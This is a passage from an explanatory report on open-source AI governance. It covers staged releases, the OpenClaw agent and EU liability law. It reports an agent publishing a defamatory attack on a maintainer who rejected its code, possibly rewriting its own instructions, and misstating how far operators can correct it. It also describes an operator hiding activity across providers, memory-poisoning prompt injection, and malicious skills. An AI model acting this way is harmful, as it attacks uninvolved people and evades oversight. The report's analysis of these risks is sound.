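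- A yellow-zone model needs extra protection. The developer might release it in stages, limit it to approved users, or offer it only on its own servers while tests continue.
- A developer must hold back a red-zone model.

The developer chooses a zone by considering what the model could do after hostile retraining, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society could cope. A country whose DNA suppliers screen every order can tolerate a more capable biology model than one whose suppliers don't. Tse and colleagues would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer can't add controls to an open model after release.

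Z.AI tried a staged release with its model GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested it first under controlled conditions. Z.AI then widened access through its own service and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until then, it could still have corrected the model for everyone or cancelled the release. This is an improvement on publishing everything on the first day, but the only evidence so far that it reduced harm is the company's description of the process.

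The framework is voluntary, and each developer decides which zone its model belongs in. It gives no numerical threshold for combining the four factors, so an outside reviewer would have the same difficulty that METR had with OpenAI's unpublished criteria. A company under pressure to match a rival could persuade itself that its model belongs in the green zone. The framework also leaves out loss of control, meaning harm from an AI system that its operators can no longer direct, because its authors see no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse.

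Tse and colleagues call for "ecosystem-level responses" when a published model turns out to belong in the red zone. Hubs could remove the model and hosts could stop running it, but the framework doesn't specify who would decide this or pay for it. It also leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm. European law makes some of those who modify models responsible as providers, but an investigator still has to identify them.

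## OpenClaw: an open-source agent with an unidentified operator

The person responsible is even harder to find when software acts by itself for days at a time. An AI agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By 26 August 2026, about 388,000 GitHub users had starred (roughly, bookmarked) it. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) describes it as the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

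In February 2026, a copy of OpenClaw published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The person who ran that copy has never given their name.

### The parties behind one copy

Suppose a user asks OpenClaw to compile a report from several websites. OpenClaw sends the request to a language model, along with relevant files and notes saved from earlier sessions. The model replies with an action, such as opening a page or running a command. OpenClaw carries out the action on the user's machine, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. The user can also schedule tasks for the agent to start without a message from anyone.

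A text file named SOUL.md specifies the personality the model should adopt. The default version describes the file to the model as "yours to evolve", and the agent can rewrite it while running.

At least five parties contribute to a copy like the one in the February incident:

- The project's maintainers write the code and choose the default settings, including the default SOUL.md.
- A model provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, runs the model that picks the actions. A user who runs an open-weight model at home has no outside provider.
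- Authors of "skills" write add-on files with instructions and code for particular tasks. Many share them on a public registry, ClawHub.
- A hosting service, such as GitHub, supplies the accounts through which the agent reaches other people.
- The operator installs the copy, chooses the model, writes the instructions and can switch everything off.

### A rejected change to matplotlib

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh is one of its volunteer maintainers. On 10 February he closed a small proposed change from an account called MJ Rathbun, which identified itself as an OpenClaw agent. The project accepts AI-generated code only if a person takes part and can show that they understand it.

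Another reason to refuse was that the task was a "good first issue", one that maintainers set aside to teach newcomers. Shambaugh had found the possible speed improvement himself, measured it and written it up, which he says took longer than making the change would have. He says this effort is wasted on an agent. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine, so they would not have merged the code from anyone.

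Early the next morning, a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" appeared on the agent's website. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces parts of it. The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, and cited his own contributions to call him a hypocrite. He says it also included invented details and personal information from the web. The account linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion and added, "Judge the code, not the coder." A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

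The account apologized on Wednesday. In the apology, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), it admitted that the attack was "personal and unfair" and promised to read projects' policies before contributing. It then kept submitting code to other projects. Reports differ on whether the attack was taken down. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reported that it was gone but couldn't determine who had removed it, while Shambaugh later wrote that it had stayed up after the apology.

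Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post and not to his account of events. His estimate is informal, but it suggests the attack did some damage among readers who saw only the agent's side.

The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article and its reporter took responsibility. Shambaugh points out that readers of Ars Technica knew whom to blame and could press for a correction. He had no identifiable person to approach about MJ Rathbun.

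### What the operator admitted

The operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymously, in a post on the agent's website. They called the project "a social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. They instructed the agent to find bugs, fix them, propose the changes and blog about the work so that the operator could follow its progress. The agent set its own reminders to check for replies.

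The operator supervised the agent lightly, in messages of five or ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh's copy of the denial includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say", presumably a slip for "did not". When the agent reported the angry reaction to the attack, the operator replied, "you should act more professional".

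The operator also switched the agent between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing. They kept the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology to Shambaugh, which begins, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

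The published SOUL.md opens with the line "Your a scientific programming God!" Its instructions to the agent are to have strong opinions, not to back down if it is right, and to champion free speech. They also include not being "an asshole" and not leaking private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. The operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not backing down were added, so the agent may have written them. Even if it did, the operator had left it free to rewrite its own instructions and hadn't checked the result.

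### Who decided to publish the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and posted the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. These estimates are one person's judgement, and Shambaugh, though well informed, was also the target of the attack.

As evidence that the agent acted autonomously, he notes that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and that the attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. Posts of about 1,000 words followed each other too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. The operator's prose has spelling mistakes and a different voice. Its apostrophes also differ, which suggests that the operator used a word processor.

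Other evidence points towards the operator, who could have sent a message at any time and waited six days before coming forward anonymously. Somebody also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading on Hacker News, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists. The last possibility is that a human posed as an agent. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that people pretending to be bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents.

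The activity record makes it likely that software ran the account overnight, but it can't show what the operator typed beforehand, and a one-sentence prompt would have been enough to start an attack. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a note that borrows Shambaugh's title, thought an OpenClaw agent might well launch such an attack by itself, but warned that prompting one to do so was also "trivial". The agent and the operator published versions of SOUL.md that match, except that the agent's copy is missing some lines at the end. The match is weak confirmation, because the operator could post to the agent's site. The operator's message history and the model providers' records could probably settle the question, but neither is public. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) still lists the deployer as unknown and the model as unidentified.

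Shambaugh argues that whether the agent acted alone or its operator wanted the attack matters less than people think, since harassment is easy and hard to trace either way. The distinction does matter for choosing a remedy. If the agent acted alone, a rule that a person must approve public posts would probably have prevented the attack. An operator who wanted the attack would have approved it, and only the risk of being identified might have deterred them.

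### What each party could have done

| | Prevent | See | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Make approval of public posts the default | The agent's public posts, like anyone else | Nothing on an installed copy |
| Model provider | Train or filter its model to refuse such attacks | Requests sent to its own models | Close the customer's account |
| Skill authors | No known role in this case | No known role | No known role |
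| GitHub | Demand a verified name for automated accounts | Public activity and complaints | Remove the post, suspend the account |
| Operator | Require approval, narrow the instructions | Everything the agent logged or published | Switch the agent off |

Rotating providers would have hidden the overall pattern from each company. It may not have hidden the attack, since whichever model wrote the post must have received enough information about Shambaugh to write it. That model's provider could have refused the request, but an automatic filter can't easily distinguish a defamatory post from harsh but fair criticism. If the provider had closed the account, the operator could have switched to one of the others they already used. If the operator was running an open-weight model on their own hardware, no provider could have intervened.

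GitHub was better placed to intervene because it hosted both the agent's account and its website. It prohibits defamatory and abusive content and could have removed the post without finding the operator, though someone would have had to judge whether the post broke the rules. Suspending the account would also have stopped the agent from submitting code to other projects on GitHub.

At every stage, the operator could have withdrawn the agent's access to the blog, demanded to see posts first, or turned off the machine. The claim, posted from the agent's account while it was still running, that an operator can do little to correct an agent "beyond adding a system prompt note" is therefore plainly wrong. The operator's reply, "you should act more professional", was about the weakest correction available. An employer has no equally simple way to control an employee as this operator had to control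 the agent.

### Tracing an agent to a person

Shambaugh somewhat overstated the difficulty when he wrote that finding the computer behind an agent is impossible in practice, though this was true for him at first. He later found clues to the operator's location and background, which he kept private because he didn't want a witch hunt. GitHub also holds account records, and an American court can order a company to disclose such records to someone suing an unnamed defendant. But a careful operator can leave little in those records besides a disposable email address.

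Under terms that took effect in April 2026, GitHub requires a human to set up every automated account, supply a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account does. Free personal accounts don't require a real name. A GitHub spokesperson had described much the same responsibility to The Register in February. The Register wrote to the agent's public email address and got no answer, and noted that GitHub doesn't say whether account holders must reply to complaints. Someone injured by an agent may therefore be unable to find the person responsible for it under GitHub's rules.

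Shambaugh wants rules that make AI agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold operators liable, and require platforms to enforce the rules. One version could work like car registration. The public would see that an account belongs to an agent with a registered operator, and the platform would hold the operator's name and disclose it only through a legal process. Maintainers could then refuse unregistered agents, and operators would have more reason to supervise their agents.

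Registration could exclude some developers, because many contribute under pseudonyms for good reasons and a platform might demand identity documents from all of them. An operator could also avoid registering an agent by running it through an ordinary personal account. Like the identity checks proposed after the xz attack, registration would probably deter careless people more than determined ones. Carelessness is the more likely explanation in this case, so registration might have helped.

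A person can prove control of an agent without giving a name. Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward by sending him a unique code and then posting it from one of the agent's accounts. The operator's post on the agent's website also showed control, since only someone with access could have put it there, but it didn't establish who they were or whether their story was true.

### The OpenClaw Foundation

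In July 2026 the project announced the OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit with charitable tax status, to keep the software open, independent and under the MIT licence. OpenClaw named ten full-time staff, six in engineering and four in operations, and said it was hiring more. Its major donors include OpenAI and the University of Michigan, which has given the most. Other companies contribute work. Tencent pays full-time maintainers for security and for ClawHub, and one core maintainer works at Red Hat.

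Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", according to the announcement. He also leads a team at OpenAI that improves OpenClaw. Linus Torvalds has similar authority over Linux, but he works for the Linux Foundation, while Steinberger works for a company that sells the models many agents run on. OpenAI has promised to keep OpenClaw independent. The foundation wants the project to be neutral, the "Switzerland of AI", and to work with any developer's model.

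Nothing suggests that OpenAI has abused this position. But it both employs the founder and donates to the foundation, which has announced no procedure for members or users to overrule him. OpenClaw's code is therefore much more open than its governance. Companies that dislike a decision can still fork the code, and Nvidia and Microsoft already build their own products on it.

The foundation can still do a lot to improve safety. It controls the official code and its default settings, can remove bad skills from ClawHub, and can pay people to fix vulnerabilities. It also convenes councils on agent identity, evaluation and use in companies. A council could produce a standard for linking agents to operators, which no volunteer could do alone.

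The foundation doesn't control anyone's copy. It can't force an update, change what an operator wrote in SOUL.md or switch off an agent that is harassing somebody. OpenClaw claims that people create 4.5 million new agents a week. The project doesn't explain how it counts them, and many may be short-lived. But suppose the figure is right and one new agent in 100,000 attacks a stranger:

4,500,000 / 100,000 = 45 attacks a week.

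The defaults matter a great deal because most users probably leave them alone. The maintainers told GitHub that users complained when the project restricted which files an agent could reach, but that looser settings could lead to security incidents. People harmed by somebody else's agent may not know that OpenClaw was involved, so they are less likely than users to complain to the project.

The project has had its own trouble with automated contributors. Some people submitted hundreds of changes at once, and others copied existing proposals to collect the badges that maintainers had used as a sign of trust. Jia Tan gained standing in the xz project in a similar way, but much more slowly. Steinberger now asks contributors for a transcript of their session with the AI tool, which shows whether they thought about the change. He doesn't mind if a model wrote the code. His requirement is similar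 to matplotlib's, since both call for a person who understands what they are submitting.

### The security record

Attackers can also take over an agent whose operator means well. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw*, a case study published on 14 May 2026 by IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, lists the main problems. By default, an agent can read any file its user can, including stored passwords and access keys, so anyone who takes control of the agent can read those files too.

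By late April 2026, OpenCVE, a service that tracks published vulnerabilities, listed more than 400 for OpenClaw, or more than two a day since the project began. Over 100 were rated high and over ten critical, the level at which a remote attacker could easily take full control without logging in. The count partly reflects how many people were looking, and a project with few reported faults may just have had less attention. The maintainers had published over 100 updates by then, and IMDA credits them with fixing many of the faults.

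Attackers have also used skills. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. Some were disguised as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers but installed software that steals data from Apple computers. It isn't clear how much of the increase came from new uploads and how much from better scanning. Skill authors could publish with little checking, whereas the xz attacker spent more than two years earning the right to publish releases.

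An attacker can also hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. IMDA gives an example with two harmless-looking notes that enter the agent's long-term memory at different times. One is an instruction to gather all the data for a financial report in one place, and the other is an instruction to copy any such collection to an external backup. When the user later asks for a report, the agent follows both notes and sends the data to the attacker. Restarting the agent doesn't help, because the notes are still in its memory.

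### Singapore's recommended controls

IMDA advises against using the open-source version for mission-critical work, such as core business systems or an individual's financial transactions. For other uses it recommends several layers of control:

- Run the agent on a separate device or cloud machine, with its own accounts and only the permissions it needs.
- Require a person to approve irreversible actions and messages sent on an organisation's behalf. Enforce this in the surrounding system, because a model may ignore or lose track of an instruction in its prompt.
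- Keep the off switch, the network rules and the logs where the agent can't change them.
- Pass outgoing traffic through a checkpoint that can block unapproved services. The checkpoint can also add passwords to requests, so that the agent never holds them.
- Test the limits by asking the agent to do something forbidden, and check what happens when a person refuses approval.
- Monitor the agent, and rebuild it from a clean copy if it behaves strangely.

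These measures are sensible, and IMDA drew on the experience of companies that had tried OpenClaw, including Microsoft and Tencent. The measures are voluntary, and IMDA gives no measurements of how much they reduce harm.

MJ Rathbun's operator had followed some of this advice three months earlier. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh. Approving material before publication and regularly supervising the agent would have helped him, but the operator did neither. Separate accounts can also make the operator harder to trace unless somebody records who owns them. IMDA asks for logs that make every action attributable, but the operator keeps the logs, and the guidance gives an injured outsider no right to see them.

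### "You and you alone"

OpenClaw's goal is personal AI that "answers to you and you alone". There is a good case for this. Someone who trusts an assistant with her email and medical appointments doesn't want it to serve an advertiser or report to a software company. People have long expected the same loyalty from lawyers and secretaries.

A secretary's loyalty has limits, though. Her employer can't order her to defame a stranger, and she can be sued if she does. An agent can't be sued, so those limits have to come from its design or from the person who runs it. IMDA treats the risks of a powerful agent as a trade-off that its user should accept deliberately, but Shambaugh suffered the consequences of someone else's choice without having accepted any risk himself.

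The slogan isn't quite accurate either. According to IMDA, an agent connected to a shared Slack channel may by default take instructions from anyone in it. And MJ Rathbun was hardly answering to its operator if, as the operator says, they told it to stop asking.

OpenClaw could honour the useful part of the promise by making sure an agent takes instructions only from its user and keeps her information private, without letting it publish freely about other people. The maintainers could ship a default that holds any post about a named person until the user has read and approved it. The user would stay in charge, and her approval would make it harder for her to claim afterwards that she hadn't known about the post. An operator could still remove the check from their own copy.

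## How European law assigns responsibility for open-source AI

OpenClaw's maintainers can't make an operator keep a safety check, but lawmakers can fine people or make them pay compensation. Three European Union laws assign most of the responsibility for open-source AI. The AI Act regulates models and systems according to their risks. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. The new Product Liability Directive determines whom an injured person can sue over a defective product. All three treat open-source developers more leniently than sellers, but their exemptions differ, so a developer may be exempt from one law and bound by another.

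### What the AI Act exempts

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as gpt-oss, can do many tasks and often becomes part of other people's products. A system is what people use, such as a program that ranks hospital patients by urgency. Most duties fall on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name.

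Article 2(12) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems, practices that the Act bans, or the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. An open-source chess tutor would usually be exempt, but an open-source triage tool sold to hospitals has to meet the same rules as a closed one.

A system can be high-risk for two reasons. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I covers AI in products that European law already regulates, such as medical devices, if the product needs an outside assessment. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and report serious incidents.

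Providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, set out in Article 53. They must document the model for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. An open-source provider needs only the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify for this exemption, it must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It doesn't have to publish the training data or code, so a model in the G7's third tier can qualify. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission ruled out licences that allow only research or that require very large companies to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licence does. A developer that charges for the model also loses the exemption.

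A company building a triage tool needs to know what the model does badly, but the exemption removes the developer's duty to tell it. The company can download the weights and run its own tests, but the weights don't reveal what the developer already knew. Article 25(4) requires suppliers to agree in writing to help the provider of a high-risk system. It exempts those who publish open-source components, but not those who publish general-purpose models. A lab would probably struggle to sign such an agreement with every company that downloads its weights.

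The exemption for open-source models ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks found. The developer must also protect the model against attackers and report serious incidents.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

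Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A common estimate of that computing power is six times the number of parameters, multiplied by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) used in training. Suppose a lab trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

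6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The model is below the threshold for systemic risk. A volunteer then fine-tunes it on 300 million tokens of medical text. Because the number of parameters stays the same, she would have to use more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider, nearly 17,000 times as many as she did.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power was used to train the original model, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ operations. The volunteer used about 1.3 × 10²⁰, less than 1/250 of that. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification.

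The test is simple to apply and spares thousands of hobbyists from paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much someone has changed a model's behaviour. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, as did planting the backdoor in Qwen, so someone who did either would not become a provider of the model.

Under Article 25(1), anyone who makes a finished AI system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider, however little computing power the change took.

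European lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI in 2026. According to the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*, the rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

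### Three positions under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with security, so it covers a flaw that lets an intruder read hospital records but not a model that misjudges a patient's symptoms without anyone interfering. It applies to software that people install and run themselves. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software that a supplier runs remotely regularly falls outside it. Under the Act, a person who works on open-source software can be in one of three positions.

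The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024) defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. It requires manufacturers to assess security risks, release products without known exploitable weaknesses and fix new ones, normally for at least five years. They must also check the components they use, including open-source code they did not buy. A manufacturer that finds a weakness in such a component must fix it in its own product, tell the maintainer and share any correction it has written. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

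An open-source software steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that systematically supports open-source software meant for commercial use and keeps it viable. Many foundations fit this description, and the OpenClaw Foundation might too. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and, in some circumstances, report attacks. The CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European rules, and a steward may not put it on the software.

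Article 64(10) exempts stewards from fines for "any infringement", although the published text refers only to the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9 and omits paragraph 2, which contains the largest ones. The omission looks like a drafting error, because the same article exempts small firms from a fine that appears only in paragraph 2.

Contributors who send code to a project they don't control have no duties under the act. An individual maintainer who gives her software away has none either, because she isn't a manufacturer unless she supplies it commercially, and only a legal person can be a steward. Merely hosting software on a public repository doesn't create a manufacturer's duties.

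#### The Commission's guidance

These positions depend largely on what counts as commercial. The Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), national authorities are expected to consult it.

According to Orrick's summary, the Commission interprets the rules fairly generously. A donation link doesn't make a project commercial, even if donations exceed its costs, unless users effectively have to donate to get access. A company that sells one version of a program and gives away a nearly identical one is a steward for the free version, while an individual who does the same has no duties for the free version. Offering paid support separately doesn't put the free software on the market. The regulation's introduction is stricter, listing charging more than cost for technical support as a possible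 sign of commercial activity.

Open-weight models fit these categories badly. The Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), repeats the act's definition of software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". The draft takes code to mean either a programmer's instructions or the binary version that a processor executes, and a weights file contains neither. To count as open-source software under the act, a program must also have openly shared source code, so a lab that publishes only weights may have nothing that qualifies. The Commission has indicated that it may publish further guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the AI Act.

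#### Reporting since September 2026

Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, as the Commission announced in *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give more detail within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same early deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The duties cover products already on sale and, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, continue after the manufacturer stops supporting them.

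A manufacturer has to report a weakness in somebody else's component only when attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. Even when it doesn't have to report the weakness, it must tell the component's maintainer, unless the maintainer already knows or the component no longer has one. If attackers had used the xz backdoor this autumn to break into a commercial version of Linux, the vendor would have had 24 hours to send a warning. Lasse Collin, who maintained xz unpaid, would have had no duty to report anything.

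### Strict liability for software

Unlike these two acts, the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets injured people claim compensation. It replaces a law from 1985 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. She must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

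Recital 13 of the directive, as reproduced by Lexaris, makes software a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Source code by itself is information, not a product. The directive doesn't mention model weights, and a court could see them as information, like source code, or as a working part of a program.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. But a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in it, as The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that an unpaid developer wrote the faulty part. It also can't rely on an "as is" clause, because the directive forbids contract terms that limit the injured person's rights.

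Several other rules matter for AI:

- A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after sale if the cause was its own update or a missing safety update within its control.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the claimant faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity and shows that her claim is likely. The manufacturer may then try to disprove it.
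- Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market counts as a manufacturer, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

Only natural persons can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. The directive doesn't cover damage to reputation, so Scott Shambaugh could not have used it over the attack that MJ Rathbun published about him.

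#### Countries that miss the deadline

The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 regime. A correction made the start date one day earlier by changing "after 9 December" in the original text to "after 8 December".

Each of the 27 member states has to write a directive into national law, which a regulation doesn't require. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. An August update to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) lists the same three as finished. Germany, which had a bill in parliament, appears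 to have been ready in time. On 1 December, Nicolas (2026) told German readers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new law would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

An injured person can lose her claim if her country is late in putting the directive into national law, because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company before then. She would have to use the older rules, under which lawyers long disputed whether software was a product. She might be able to sue the state for missing the deadline, but that would be a separate and harder case.

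### A triage tool misjudges a patient

A hypothetical case shows how the three laws fit together. It is set in October 2028, when all the rules should apply under the current schedule.

The lab described earlier publishes its 70-billion-parameter model for free under an open-source licence and earns nothing from it. The volunteer fine-tunes the model on medical text and uploads her version, also for free. In September 2028 a company builds a triage tool on that version and sells it to a hospital. The tool reads a nurse's notes and ranks the patients in the emergency department. It gives a woman with an unusual heart attack a low priority. She waits four hours and suffers permanent heart damage.

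| | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Copyright policy and training summary | Perhaps a steward's duties, if weights count as software | Exempt if the release was non-commercial |
| Volunteer | None | None | Exempt |
| Company | All the duties of a high-risk provider | None, if the tool is a medical device | Liable for the whole tool, including the model |
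| Hospital | Human oversight, logs, reporting of serious incidents | None as a user | Not liable for merely using the tool |

The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to the company's product because the act excludes medical devices, whose own regulations already include security requirements. If the company had sold a program for booking hospital beds, which isn't a medical device, it would have been a manufacturer under the act. Even then, the act would be relevant to the patient's injury only if somebody had exploited a weakness, for instance by activating a trigger hidden in the model's weights.

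#### Whom she can sue

The patient's best option is to sue the company. It is in much the same position as Tidepool, which became the manufacturer of a product based on community code. She doesn't have to find out whether the lab, the volunteer or the company's own engineers caused the error, because the company is liable for the complete tool. If the company is based outside the EU, she can sue its importer or authorised representative instead.

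The patient still has to prove a defect. One wrong ranking isn't enough, because even a good triage tool misjudges some patients. Her lawyers would need to show that the tool fell short of the safety people are entitled to expect, and they might ask for the company's test results on women with similar symptoms. Because the model's weights are open, once the company discloses which version it used, an independent expert can download them and run hundreds of comparable cases without access to the company's servers.

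The company could defend itself by arguing that nobody could have discovered the fault with the scientific knowledge available when it sold the tool. Reed Smith reports that Germany keeps this defence for most products and that Finland will continue to exclude it, so a patient who would lose in Germany might win in Finland.

She can also sue the hospital under national medical law if its staff relied on the ranking carelessly. She gets no money under the AI Act, but Article 86 entitles her to have the hospital explain what part the system played in the decision. Few people had this right before, and the explanation can help her contest the decision.

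The lab's position depends on how it makes money. If it also sells access to the model on its own servers and publishes the weights to attract customers, the claimant could argue that the free release was part of a business and that the lab supplied a defective component. The lab would reply that nobody paid for that copy, and that the fault might have come from the volunteer's fine-tuning. No court appears to have decided such a case.

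The patient has only an ordinary negligence claim against the volunteer, and it would be hard to show that the volunteer owed a duty of care to patients she had never heard of. Even if the patient won, the volunteer might not have the money to pay damages.

#### Where nobody is covered

In a case with no company involved, a man with chest pain runs the volunteer's model on his own laptop and asks it whether he should go to hospital. The answer is that he should rest, and he has a heart attack at home. The lab and the volunteer are exempt from strict liability if they acted non-commercially, and nobody sold him a product. He has the same weak negligence claim, but no company or hospital to sue.

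A hospital might also build the tool itself, with its programmers downloading the volunteer's model and connecting it to the patient records. Under the AI Act, the hospital would then be both the provider and the deployer. The directive also covers people who make a product for their own use, but only if they put it into service in the course of a commercial activity. A private clinic probably meets that condition, but it is less certain that a public hospital does if it doesn't charge its patients.

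Finally, the company may be bankrupt by the time the patient wins. The directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who can't recover damages from anyone.

### The case for exempting volunteers, and its cost

Open-source organisations objected to the Cyber Resilience Act as soon as the Commission proposed it in 2022, warning of a "chilling effect on open source software development", according to the encyclopaedia article *Cyber Resilience Act*. The 2022 draft of the liability rules, quoted in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, reflected the same concern and excluded non-commercial open-source software "in order not to hamper innovation or research".

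Strict liability applies even to developers who were careful, and it would be especially hard on volunteers. Suppose a free model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an injury that costs €2 million. The expected cost is €2,000 a year. A company with 100 hospital customers could cover it by adding €20 to each customer's annual bill. A volunteer has no customers to charge and would risk losing her home. Many volunteers would stop publishing, and others would publish anonymously, which would make faults harder to report and correct.

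Nobody appears to have measured how many volunteers would leave. The prediction is plausible for an overstretched volunteer such as Collin, but much less convincing for a lab that spends millions of euros training a model and can afford insurance.

The exemption moves the cost of the harm, without reducing it, to the company that integrates the software, or to the victim if there is no such company. Holding the integrator liable makes sense in the triage case. The company chose the model, knew that patients would depend on it, could test it for that purpose and was paid. Liability also gives the company a reason to examine a free component properly, which few users of xz had done. But the integrator cannot recover its losses from an exempt developer, and a small company may not be able to examine a 70-billion-parameter model in depth.

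Leaving the cost with the victim is harder to defend. The man with the laptop arguably accepted a risk, but his children did not. The exemption can also benefit rich companies that give models away for strategic reasons, because it depends on whether the activity is commercial, not on whether the developer could afford to pay.

Lawmakers have several ways to narrow the gap. The Cyber Resilience Act lets the Commission create voluntary security checks for open-source software, which users, manufacturers and public bodies could pay for. These would save maintainers some work, but they wouldn't find a medical error. National compensation funds could help people like the man with the laptop. Lawmakers could also model a liability law on the AI Act, whose exemption ends when a model becomes powerful enough to pose systemic risk. The law could exempt individuals and small non-profits but hold large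 developers responsible for faults that were in the weights when they published them, though not for changes other people made.

Such a rule would face opposition. In 2025 the Commission abandoned its proposal for a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on carelessness, the only claims an injured person can bring against an exempt developer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over reviving such rules. A Green member rejected innovation as an argument against them: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison fits a company that sells AI better than a volunteer who gives it away, since phone chargers are usually sold.

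Britain is considering a similar change. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed extending strict product liability to software and AI. The Legal 500 expects the Commission's final report in late 2027. The government would then decide whether to legislate.

### Released weights in American law

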